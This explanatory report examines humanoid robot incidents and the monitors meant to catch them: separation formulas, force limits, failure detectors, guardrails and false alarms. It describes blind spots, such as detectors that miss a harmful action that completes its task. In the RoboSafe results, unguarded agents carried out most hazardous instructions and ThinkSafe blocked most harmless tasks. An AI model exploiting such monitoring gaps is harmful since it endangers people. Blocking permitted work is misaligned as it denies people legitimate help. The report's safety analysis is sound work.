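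Someone from the rental company said that once the robot had received its instruction, it could not promptly interrupt the performance. This accounts for the injury better than any theory about the robot's intentions, but it doesn't explain why the robot couldn't stop. The routine might not have allowed a stop partway through, or the operator might not have reached a stop button in time. Zhou Di, an engineer whom 胡 interviewed, thought that emergency stops at shows can be badly placed or assigned to people who haven't practised with them. Cutting the power mid-kick, while the robot is standing on one leg, could also make it fall onto the child.

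A delay in stopping makes a safety line less useful. If a child runs at speed v, the operator takes time t₁ to react and the robot takes time t₂ to stop, the line has to stand at least

$$d = v\,(t_1 + t_2)$$

beyond the furthest point the robot can reach. With invented but plausible values of 2 metres per second, one second and two seconds, that is 6 metres. A line one metre beyond the robot's reach would give the operator half a second. It would be enough for children who obey it, but not for the ones it was supposed to protect.

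Spectators had more warning at some shows than at others. In Linyi, staff had told them to keep away, although a small child may not have understood why. In Xinjiang, the punches were a fair warning that a kick might follow, but nobody had marked how far the leg would reach, and the kick's direction was hard to predict because the robot turned first. The children in Xiangyang had the least warning, because they were on a museum visit and the adults in charge of the robot had misjudged the distance.

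In all three cases, a parent who wondered whether the robot was hostile would have correctly decided that it was performing. That may have made things worse, because people let children stand near a dancer but not near someone throwing punches in anger. Like the dance in Cupertino, the kicks were expressive but unsafe. The audience recognised them as a performance, but they still had enough force to injure.

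A show can give its organisers a reason to accept more danger. Zhou told 胡 that, for the sake of the effect, many performance projects don't reduce the robot's torque or range of movement. A gentler kick would have signalled just as well that the robot can do martial arts, but it wouldn't have looked as impressive.

### The push in Saratov

The incident in Saratov, Russia, is harder to classify because people disagree about its cause and even about whether it was an accident. In footage that surfaced on September 1, 2026, a man offers his hand to a humanoid robot in an electronics shop, gets no response and pushes it. *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026), a report in The Beijing News (新京报), describes a small hop followed by an attempted kick, which the man dodged. Employees then switched the robot off.

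The shop posted the video itself. *Robot in Russian Store Kicks Back After Being Pushed* (Guevara, 2026) quotes the shop's message that the robot, named Syoma, "lost control and tried to attack a shopper" for reasons that were "still a mystery". The message added that the shopper had left with a mild scare "and perhaps a new iPhone". It reads more like an advertisement than an incident report, and the shop hadn't said whether the cause was a fault, remote control or a stunt.

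Four readings have some support or at least some supporters.

Many viewers thought the robot was retaliating in self-defense. It could do this without being angry, since a programmer could write software that detects a push and aims a kick at whoever is in front. Such a kick would be preparation for harm if its purpose was to hurt the man. Open Magazine's *Push a robot, get a kick?* found no evidence that the robot got angry, and nobody has produced evidence of such a program.

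**Balance recovery.** Open Magazine points out that a pushed humanoid may have to reposition its legs quickly, and that a leg coming forward can look like a kick. The timing matters here. If nothing corrects a small tilt θ₀, it grows roughly as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the robot's centre of mass. For a height of 70 centimetres, a tilt of one degree becomes about 21 degrees within a second. A robot that needs to step to save itself therefore has to start well within that second.

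The accounts disagree about the timing. In Open Magazine's account, the robot begins to move almost immediately. *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026), in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, reports that it responded a few seconds later with martial-arts-style punches and kicks. Both could be right if the hop was the balance recovery and the kicks had another cause. A badly confused controller might make a robot stumble about for several seconds, as the robots on the cranes did, but would be unlikely to produce a fighting stance.

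The robot may have been running a preset routine. *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине* (Jin, 2026), on a Russian technology site, describes the stance. Humanoids can perform stored sequences of punches and kicks, as in shows like the one in Xinjiang. A stored sequence would also explain why the robot ignored the handshake, if it was standing there until something started the next movement.

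**Remote control.** A person could have steered the robot or pressed a button after seeing the push. A robot can also kick because it is copying a person's kick. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* records that in December 2025 a Unitree G1 kicked the engineer whose movements it was copying. One of the reports summarised there attributes the kick to a delay between his movement and the robot's. The catalogue nevertheless calls the event a malfunction, and it labels some articles about it as incidents, in which harm occurs, and others as hazards, in which harm only might occur.

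The footage can't separate these readings, but the robot's own records could.

| Reading | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Retaliation | Software registers the push, locates the man and selects a kick aimed at him |
| Balance recovery | Leg commands begin a fraction of a second after the jolt and change with the robot's tilt |
| Preset routine | Joint commands match a stored sequence, wherever the man happens to be |
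| Remote control | An outside command arrives just before the movement |

More than one row could be true. An operator might press a button that starts a stored routine, and the robot might correct its balance throughout. The records also wouldn't show whether the operator pressed the button to hurt the customer or as part of a scene they had agreed on together. To find out, an investigator would need the uncut recording, including anything filmed earlier, and statements from the customer and the staff.

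Several people suspect that the shop staged the incident. Jin does so because the woman behind the counter showed almost no concern. That is weak evidence, since she might have seen the robot perform its kicks every day. The shop published the video and made jokes, which is better evidence that it wanted attention, but it might have done the same after a real accident. The subheading of Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* also raises the possibility that the clip is "AI slop". Jin and Open Magazine both illustrated their articles with AI-generated pictures, which are not evidence that the event happened.

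The published descriptions best fit a stored fighting routine that somebody started by remote control, and publicity is a plausible motive. But the reports are incomplete and partly contradictory, and a log file could prove this judgement wrong.

If the man in the video wasn't in on it, he knew only that the robot hadn't taken his hand. He couldn't tell from its stillness whether it had a preprogrammed kick or an operator across the room. But he could have foreseen that a two-legged machine would move its legs when he pushed it, and that he was standing close enough to be hit.

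### Which incidents become known

Videos go viral because they are startling, so viral videos are a biased sample of what robots do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 robots thrash about without touching anyone and another 100 each crush somebody's finger. If 10% of the thrashing incidents go viral but only 1% of the crushed fingers do, the public sees ten frightening videos without an injury and one video with an injury, even though the two events were equally common.

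The setting also affects which incidents become public. Spectators at a show already have their phones out, while malfunctions during development usually stay out of public view, heise notes. But even injuries at shows can go unnoticed. The kick in Xiangyang drew wide attention only around the time of the settlement, and a former rental operator told 胡 that he had heard of colleagues' robots bumping into children. He blamed the operators, who need no licence and can learn the controls in an hour or two.

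No one can calculate an accident rate from these cases because nobody has counted the shows. 胡 cites a business database that listed 153,000 companies connected with robot rental in China in April 2026. If each put on one show a week, there would be about 8 million shows a year, and a handful of known kicks would be a tiny proportion of them. But many of those companies may never have rented out a humanoid, and reporters may never have heard about many of the kicks.

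The reported causes have their own bias, because most come from people with something to lose. After a road accident in China, the traffic police issue a document that apportions responsibility. A lawyer whom 胡 interviewed pointed out that robot injuries often have no comparable independent investigator, so the injured person has to go to court. The businesses that ran the robots supplied the explanations for Linyi and for Liv's H1. Both explanations are somewhat more believable because they are unflattering. One company admitted that it ran a robot it couldn't stop promptly, and the other admitted that it started the wrong program. The shop in Saratov said only that the cause was unknown.

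## What automated monitors measure

A monitor on the robot in Saratov could have registered the push, the speed of every joint and the distance to the customer, details that viewers can't reliably get from a video. Engineers usually build monitors to detect that a person is too close, that a task is going wrong or that an action is hazardous in its surroundings, not to work out a robot's purpose. The same wave, lunge or dance may trigger one of these monitors but not another.

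### Distance and speed

Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot has to stay far enough from people that it can stop before it touches them. Scanners or cameras measure where people are, and a controller slows or stops the robot when the gap gets too small. The smallest permitted gap comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated. As Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, explain, it is the sum of six distances:

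$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C is how far part of a body can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

A robot that brakes evenly travels at half its initial speed on average while it brakes. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses this to simplify the formula:

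$$S_p = (v_r + v_h)\,T_r + \left(\frac{v_r}{2} + v_h\right)T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here v_r and v_h are the speeds at which the robot and the person approach each other, T_r is the reaction time and T_s is the stopping time.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the constant speed that the specification uses. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and the last three terms add up to 0.3 metres. If its hand is moving towards the person at 0.5 metres per second, the gap has to be at least

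$$(0.5 + 1.6)\times 0.1 + (0.25 + 1.6)\times 0.3 + 0.3 \approx 1.07 \text{ m}$$

At 1.5 metres per second, the same sum gives about 1.32 metres, so a livelier gesture triggers a stop when the person is 25 centimetres further away.

In both cases, 64 centimetres of the gap is the distance the person could walk before the robot came to rest. A seated diner is unlikely to cover that distance, but a system that assumes a walking person would stop the robot anyway.

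In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) count only the part of the robot's velocity that lies along the line between robot and person. A hand waving from side to side in front of somebody has almost no velocity along that line, even when it moves quickly.

| Movement | Speed towards the person | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
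| Lively sideways wave | About 0 m/s | 0.94 m |
| Gentle high-five | 0.5 m/s | 1.07 m |
| Lively high-five | 1.5 m/s | 1.32 m |
| Lunge | 1.5 m/s | 1.32 m |

If the person is 1.2 metres away, this rule lets the wave continue but stops both the lunge and the lively high-five. Nothing in the formula distinguishes the high-five from the lunge, so the rule does not measure purpose, even though allowing the wave and stopping the lunge makes it look as if it does.

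Some systems don't use the direction of movement. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory system whose stop zone consists of a sphere around each link of the robot's arm. The spheres grow when the robot speeds up and shrink when it slows down. Since a sphere extends equally far on every side, a fast sideways wave would enlarge the zone as much as a lunge at the same speed.

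### What needless stops cost

A robot that stops for everyone who might walk into it loses a lot of working time. Rearranging the formula gives the highest speed at which a robot may approach a person a distance d away. The result below uses the settings from Parma and colleagues, which were a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres.

| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed towards them |
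|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.01 m/s |

In one study, researchers simulated a robot arm that moved objects for 15,000 seconds while a person, whose movements came from a recording, moved around it. Under the standard rule, the arm averaged 15% of its normal speed and completed 41 laps of its route. It completed 994 laps with one of the researchers' own controllers, which uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and arm, and lets the arm swerve. But the swerving arm strayed far from its path, and the researchers warn that such deviations can confuse the operator. A monitor can thus interrupt a robot less often but make its movement less predictable. The researchers' other controller limits how far the arm may swerve, and it cut the average deviation by 63%.

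The factory system with the growing spheres did better than one would expect from a fixed zone. Its interventions lengthened total production time by 11% compared with running without them.

A system can also slow the robot before it has to stop it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells with two nested fields. The robot runs at full speed while the person is outside the outer field, slows in proportion as they approach the inner one, and stops when they enter it. Suppose the fields end at 2 metres and 1 metre. When a guest stands 1.25 metres away, the robot moves at a quarter of its normal speed, so a two-second wave takes eight seconds. It is unclear whether people would still recognise it as a greeting. One participant in the study of wearable arms said that creeping made them nervous, so slowing a gesture could make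 it safer but also more worrying.

Safe distances are harder to calculate for humanoids. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anybody who steps through. Every extra second the robot needs to stop adds 1.6 metres to the required distance, and the stopping time depends on the robot's balance and its point in the stride. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. The paper therefore treats its distance as a worst-case bound, not a certified separation.

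A dance would be difficult for any of these systems. The arms swing in every direction, so the required gap keeps changing, and in a busy restaurant somebody is nearly always inside it. A separation monitor would presumably have stopped the robot in Cupertino before it reached the table, because diners were nearby. Stopping would have been right, even without any evidence of an attack. But the formula doesn't account for a pot of hot broth, so a robot that kept its distance from people could still have knocked one over.

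Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that the usual sensors in these systems can hardly distinguish people from machines, so the robot also slows down when a delivery cart rolls past. They suggest adding thermal cameras.

### Limits on force

A robot that always has to stop before contact can't give a high-five. Power and force limiting allows it to touch people as long as the contact is gentle enough. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that engineers convert the largest acceptable contact into a limit on speed. If a part of the body behaves like a spring of stiffness k, it has absorbed an energy of F²/2k by the time the force reaches F. Setting this equal to the kinetic energy of the impact gives

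$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}$$

where m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and of the body part.

For example, with a force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, a robot mass of 5 kilograms and a body mass of 40 kilograms, the speed limit is 0.42 metres per second. If the robot's mass were 1.25 kilograms, the limit would be 0.80 metres per second, so lighter arms can gesture faster near people.

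The limits depend on where the robot makes contact. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition lists limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body. A high-five lands on a palm and a slap on a cheek, so a system that knew where the hand would land could apply different limits to them. It would still be measuring injury, so it would pass a slap that stayed within the limit for a cheek and fail a high-five that exceeded the limit for a palm.

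The standard for industrial robots also wasn't written for robot waiters or entertainers. Hartmann and colleagues note that its first part excludes service robots intended to interact with the public.

### A detector that looks for slow progress

Robots that run on vision-language-action models also fail in ways that don't involve people, such as grasping the wrong object or getting stuck. Failure detectors are designed to catch these errors while the robot is still moving. Many of them use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it turns camera images into movement commands.

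Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a detector to read from these activations how much of a task remains. They used only successful runs. If a run lasts T seconds, the remaining share at time t is

$$\zeta_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}$$

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, so nobody has to label anything by hand. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations z plus a constant, to predict that share:

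$$\hat\zeta_t = w^\top z_t + b$$

When the robot is working, the detector compares this estimate with what would remain in an average successful run of length μ:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

The monitor raises an alarm if its score rises above a threshold. For example, suppose successful runs take 20 seconds on average. After 10 seconds, half the task should remain. If the activations resemble those of a robot that has only just begun, the probe might estimate that 0.8 of the task remains. The score is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which would set off an alarm at a threshold of 0.2.

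Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 simulated runs of six manipulation tasks. Half the runs failed. They compared the probe with SAFE, a detector that also learns from failed runs, and with Robometer, a separate model with four billion parameters that estimates progress from video. The table shows the share of failures each method had caught by various points in a run, with false alarms allowed on 5% of successful runs.

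| Detector | By 25% of the run | By 50% | By 75% | By the end | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% of the run |
| SAFE, version with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| SAFE, version without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| Robometer, as supplied | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% | 67% |
| Robometer, after extra training | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% | 56% |

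The probe missed about a third of the failures, and most of its alarms came in the second half of a run. But it needs no failed runs and takes about 0.03 milliseconds per check, compared with roughly half a second for Robometer.

On a real arm, the probe's performance varied a lot between tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often it gave a higher score to a moment after a failure than to a moment of normal work, where guessing would achieve 0.5. It scored 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy and 0.80 for putting a knife into a bowl, but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. They suggest that a few spilled beans may hardly change the activations. But the probe scored 0.84 on pouring when they trained it on other tasks, so with only 20 runs per task, some of the variation may be chance.

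### A detector that learns from failures

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, start from a different problem. A robot that drops a carrot may have done everything right until then, so labelling the whole run a failure teaches a detector that good movements are bad. They gave their detector one label per run, success or failure, and let it find the bad moment by itself. Training rewards it for two things:

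- The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful one.
- Within a failed run, scores should be higher on average after the sharpest rise than before it.

The researchers then set an alarm threshold for each moment of a run, using successful runs they had kept aside. Their settings allow between 15% and 25% of successful runs to cause a false alarm, compared with 5% in the progress probe's test.

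Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Their detector reached 86% on familiar tasks and 71% on new ones, using the same robot model and simulator as the progress probe but a different set of tasks. If it raised false alarms in 20% of successful runs, 86% would mean that it caught about 92% of failures. The progress probe's figures in the table give a balanced accuracy of about 80%. Park and colleagues' detector therefore probably catches more failures, but partly because it is allowed to interrupt more successful runs.

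In another simulator, the detector's alarms came on average 2% to 8% of a run before the failure began, as judged by an AI model that watched the recordings. In a 20-second task, that is 0.4 to 1.6 seconds, which would be enough to stop many robot arms. But this is an average over the failures that the detector caught, so some warnings came later than that.

### Would an expressive detour count as a failure?

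None of these experiments included one, so the answer has to come from how the detectors work.

The progress probe would probably flag a long gesture. If a robot stops halfway through a 20-second task and waves for five seconds, the remaining work stays the same while time passes. The score rises by 5/20, or 0.25, and stays there unless the robot makes up the time. A half-second glance would add only 0.025. The probe should therefore flag a robot that stops to greet every guest, but not the lamp that looks at a book before moving towards it.

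Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately don't penalise a robot for being ahead of schedule, since finishing early is usually good. A lunge could therefore pass unnoticed. If a robot reaches for a cup much too fast while someone's face is in the way, the activations may still indicate excellent progress.

Developers could train the probe on runs that include the gesture. The average run would then be longer, and the probe could learn to count the wave as part of the task. This should work if the robot waves every time, but if it waves in only some runs, those runs would still look slow. Dances are also difficult because they repeat movements. The probe uses only the current activations, so if the third wave of the arm produced the same activations as the first, the probe would give the same estimate of what remained.

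Park and colleagues' detector might handle hesitation better. They mention "a momentary hesitation" in a successful run as the sort of movement that most resembles failure, and they train the detector to score such moments lower than real failures. It might therefore not flag a robot that pauses to show doubt and then picks up the right cup. But the detector would have learned only that the pause was harmless to the task, and it could score a pause before a blow just as low.

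Other systems check movements before the robot makes them. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that rates each action chunk and has the robot's model generate another if the rating is too low. It classified 95% of chunks correctly, let through 2% of the bad ones, and took about 184 milliseconds per check. With the verifier, the robot's success rate in simulation rose from 31% to 38%.

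The verifier's training labels come from estimates of how much each chunk helps the robot complete its task, with penalties for chunks that precede events such as collisions and dropped objects. A flourish doesn't help to move a cup, so the verifier might reject it and get a plainer movement instead. The robot would become less expressive without any alarm or stop. That might suit a factory, but it would defeat the purpose of a robot designed to greet people.

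### Judging an action by its context

A microwave is safe to switch on when it contains soup, but not when it contains a metal fork. *RoboSafe* (2025) uses a similar example to explain why a guardrail has to consider the surroundings as well as the action. The system it presents protects household robots whose actions a vision-language model chooses. It needs no access to the inside of that model. Before each action, it goes through four steps:

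1. A second vision-language model lists the objects in the camera image, with properties such as being sharp.
2. The system retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory that starts with eight examples.
3. The second model reasons about the proposed action with the help of those cases, then writes short tests in computer code, such as a check on whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer.
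4. The system runs the tests and blocks the action if any of them detects a hazard.

It also derives rules about order from the instruction, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot omits a required step, the system inserts it.

The tests used three robot agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a simulated home, with instructions from a collection called SafeAgentBench. One set of instructions was hazardous, such as pouring water on a switched-on laptop, and another was harmless. The table gives averages over the three agents for the new system and five alternatives.

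| Guardrail | Refused a hazardous instruction for the right reason | Carried out a hazardous instruction | Completed a harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 84% | 96% |
| RoboSafe | 90% | 5% | 89% |
| ThinkSafe | 87% | 8% | 24% |
| GuardAgent | 33% | 54% | 54% |
| AgentSpec | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Poex | 11% | 75% | 39% |

ThinkSafe, in which a model assesses the potential harm of every action, does almost as well as RoboSafe except in the last column. It prevented about three in four of the harmless tasks that unguarded robots completed, while RoboSafe prevented about one in thirteen. AgentSpec, which relies on fixed rules that people write in advance, hardly interfered with harmless tasks but allowed most of the hazardous ones.

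RoboSafe was much weaker on hazards that build up over several steps. With it, robots made a safe plan for 37% of the longer tasks that had these hazards, compared with 10% without a guardrail.

This approach could allow a wave with an empty hand and block the same wave with a knife. It could also, in principle, refuse to start a dance beside a pot of broth, whereas a separation monitor can't take the pot into account. These examples are inferences, and they depend on the robot choosing named actions such as "pick up" or "turn on". The checks apply to the named action, so a robot that carried out "hand over the cup" with a violent swing might pass them all. A vision-language-action model outputs only target positions, so a guardrail would first have to work out that a series of positions amounted to a wave.

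The closest any of these tests comes to expressive movement is a demonstration in which a small real arm was supposed to pick up a knife and swing it wildly, which *RoboSafe* calls "scary". The guardrail stopped the arm after it had picked up the knife. That was sensible, but the demonstration had no harmless counterpart, such as an arm that picks up a knife to slice bread or swings a paper fan, so it can't show whether the guardrail responded to the wild swinging or just to the knife.

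Context judges can be too slow when they watch a movement already under way. Park and colleagues asked a vision-language model at every step whether a robot had failed. The model was 71% accurate, against 84% for their own detector, and took 2.3 seconds per answer. A hand moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel about 3.5 metres in that time. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that even a correct safety decision may be useless if it comes too late. RoboSafe avoids part of this problem by checking an action before the robot starts it, but it can't stop a swing that has already begun.

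### No greetings in the test sets

The progress probe's real-world tasks involved two open bags, coffee beans, a knife, a block and a spoon. Park and colleagues used coloured cubes, a carrot, a toy duck, a bowl and a plate. Sun and colleagues trained and tested on simulated manipulation, and the examples in the RoboSafe tests are household chores, some sabotaged. None of the tasks these papers describe is a wave, a nod, a high-five or a dance.

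This affects false-alarm rates as well as detection rates. Park and colleagues' method guarantees that no more than a chosen share of successful runs will cause an alarm, but only if the new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. They acknowledge that this condition holds only approximately when the task is new. A robot that learned to move carrots and then bows to a guest is much further from meeting it, so with the share set at 15%, the monitor could raise false alarms on almost every bow or on none.

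The tests also don't measure how well monitors detect attacks. A failure detector learns to recognize when a robot doesn't complete its task. A robot that smoothly hits a person as instructed has completed its task, so the detector may not flag it. RoboSafe's collection contains malicious instructions, and the guardrail blocked most of them, but the wording or the choice of object usually revealed the harmful purpose. The comparison of high-fives and slaps suggested earlier for human observers would also test monitors on the harder case, as long as the instructions didn't reveal the purpose.

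## False alarms when harm is rare

When harmless movements vastly outnumber those that are preparation for harm, almost all of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it classifies nearly every movement correctly.

### One real alarm in a thousand

Nobody has measured how often a robot's movement is preparation for harm, so the figures here are only illustrative. Assume that one movement in 100,000 is, and that a monitor catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million movements:

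- 100 are preparation for harm, and the monitor flags 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are not, and the monitor flags 99,999 of them.

That makes 100,098 alarms, of which 99 are real, or about one in 1,000. If a robot makes 1,000 movements a day, its operators get ten false alarms a day and a real one about every 100 days.

Lowering the false-alarm rate would improve this far more than catching all 100 dangerous movements, which would add only one real alarm.

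| Harmless movements flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 100,000, roughly the base rate. The failure detectors described earlier raised false alarms in 5% to 25% of successful runs. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a run can contain many movements. But even if every run contained 100 movements, false alarms in 5% of runs would mean about one per 2,000 movements.

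Showing that a monitor was this good would also take a long time. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 harmless movements in a row without an alarm. At 1,000 movements a day, that takes about 300 days.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the assumed base rate. With the original monitor, about one alarm in 11 would be real if one movement in 1,000 were preparation for harm, but only about one alarm in 100,000 would be real if one movement in 10 million were.

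### When a probably false alarm justifies a stop

It doesn't follow that operators should ignore these alarms. Let p be the probability that a movement will cause harm unless someone stops it, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the cost of the harm. On average, stopping costs (1 − p)C and carrying on costs pL, so stopping is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

If the harm is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, this threshold is one in 10,001. After an alarm, p is about one in 1,000, or about ten times the threshold. If the operators stopped the robot at every alarm, then for every 1,011 alarms they would make 1,010 needless stops and prevent one harm as bad as 10,000 needless stops. They should therefore stop the robot every time.

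Before the monitor reports, p is one in 100,000, so the robot should carry on. If the monitor raises no alarm, p falls to about one in 10 million. The monitor is useful because an alarm raises p above the threshold, even though almost all alarms are false.

The ratio of 10,000 depends on values as well as facts. If a needless stop costs a restaurant $5 in lost time, the ratio implies that the harm costs $50,000, which is too much for a bruise and far too little for a death. With this monitor, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm costs at least about 1,000 times as much as a stop.

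The rule also assumes that a stop always prevents the harm. If only one stop in ten came soon enough, the threshold would rise to about one in 1,000, and the alarm would fall just short of justifying a stop.

### When stopping is dangerous

A needless stop can do more harm than wasting time. Agility's engineers have explained that a walking robot may fall if it loses power, and may drop its load if it goes into a safe state. Suppose that one stop in 1,000 makes a humanoid fall on somebody, and that this is as bad as the harm the monitor is meant to prevent. The risk of a fall then adds 10,000 / 1,000 = 10 units to the average loss from a stop, raising it from 1 unit to 11. The threshold rises to about one in 900, and it is now better to let the robot carry on after an alarm.

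Halting can also be dangerous if someone is relying on the robot, for example to steady them on the stairs. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI-run robots and defences against them, argues that losing the use of a robot at a critical time can be as serious as an obviously hazardous action. It recommends that tests of monitors report how often the monitor intervenes and how much delay it adds, as well as how much safer it makes the robot. The intervention rate is needed to work out how much harm false alarms do.

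### How false alarms change people's responses

Designers often accept many false alarms because they fear misses more. They usually set thresholds so low that the slightest deviation triggers an alarm, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Operators then lose trust, react more slowly and respond less often, which researchers call the cry wolf phenomenon.

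Even one false alarm can slow drivers' response to a later warning. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers faced three situations in which they could be warned to move over for an emergency vehicle. Those whose first two warnings were true moved over faster in the third situation than those who had received at least one false alarm. The study detected no difference between drivers who had received one false alarm and those who had received two.

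Hospital staff seem to respond to a larger share of alarms when there are fewer of them. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers who used a patient monitor's default settings with 15 whose settings suited the patient's condition and produced fewer alarms. The reported statistic (F = 29.05) implies that the second group's response rate was about two standard deviations higher, which is a very large gap. Across all 30 people, a higher workload from alarms went with a lower response rate (a correlation of −0.54). The second group may have had more time for each alarm, so the study isn't clear evidence that people had lost trust in the alarms.

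Other results conflict. In the second experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants looking for road hazards ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings at similar rates despite different false-alarm rates. One earlier study found a benefit, because people who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed something.

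None of these experiments involved robots, and their false-alarm rates were far below 999 in 1,000. But at that rate, an operator's experience would be misleading. Someone who ignored 100 alarms in a row would have about a 91% chance of seeing nothing bad happen, and could reasonably conclude that the monitor was useless. Staff would prevent 99 of the 100 harms if they acted on every alarm, about 50 if they acted on only half, and none if they switched the monitor off.

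### A bag of Doritos in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and three friends waited for a ride home from football practice. The school district ran its camera footage through Omnilert, a gun-detection program, which issued an alert at 7:04 p.m.

The students later sued. Their complaint states that the software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the bag alone had not triggered the alert. The Banner quotes the finding that the perceived threat came from "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle". He was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. The software had misread a pose, as an onlooker might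 misread a robot's raised arm.

Omnilert's staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it. A timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows that two school safety officials and a police representative then looked at the alert and cancelled it by 7:06 p.m.

But the principal had also received the alert, for her information only. She opened the video from a text message, enlarged it, and didn't notice the cancellation. At 7:17 p.m. she contacted the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23 p.m. in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The report didn't mention the software's uncertainty or the reviewers' decision.

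According to the complaint, at least six police cars then pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with their guns drawn. They handcuffed and searched all four and found no weapon (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

People corrected the software's mistake within two minutes, 17 minutes before the police arrived. The police still came because the cancellation didn't reach everyone who had seen the alert. The same could happen if a robot's monitor sent alarms to several employees and one of them cut the power, not knowing that another had cleared the alarm.

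Matthews reports that Omnilert's review filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than four flags in 10,000 required a police call. The lawsuit calls more than 99% of the alerts false positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects worth checking. Still, the low share of alerts that required police suggests that a 90% score shouldn't be taken as a 90% chance of a gun. Testing this properly would require knowing how often alerts with that score involved guns.

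Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* describes how the same product also missed a real gun in January 2025, when a student killed another student and himself. The school district blamed the position of the cameras. If that is right, the software had no usable view of the gun, so a lower alarm threshold would have produced more false alarms without preventing this miss.

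The inspector general recommended that the Baltimore County district review how many people receive alerts, have staff view alerts in an app instead of text messages, and train staff twice a year. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawsuit, filed on November 17, 2026, seeks damages and an order barring the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

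### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Park and colleagues set their alarm thresholds using successful runs they had kept aside. Researchers call this method conformal prediction.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) set the threshold for each task at the highest score in any of 19 successful runs. If the next successful run is of the same sort as those 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new run exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

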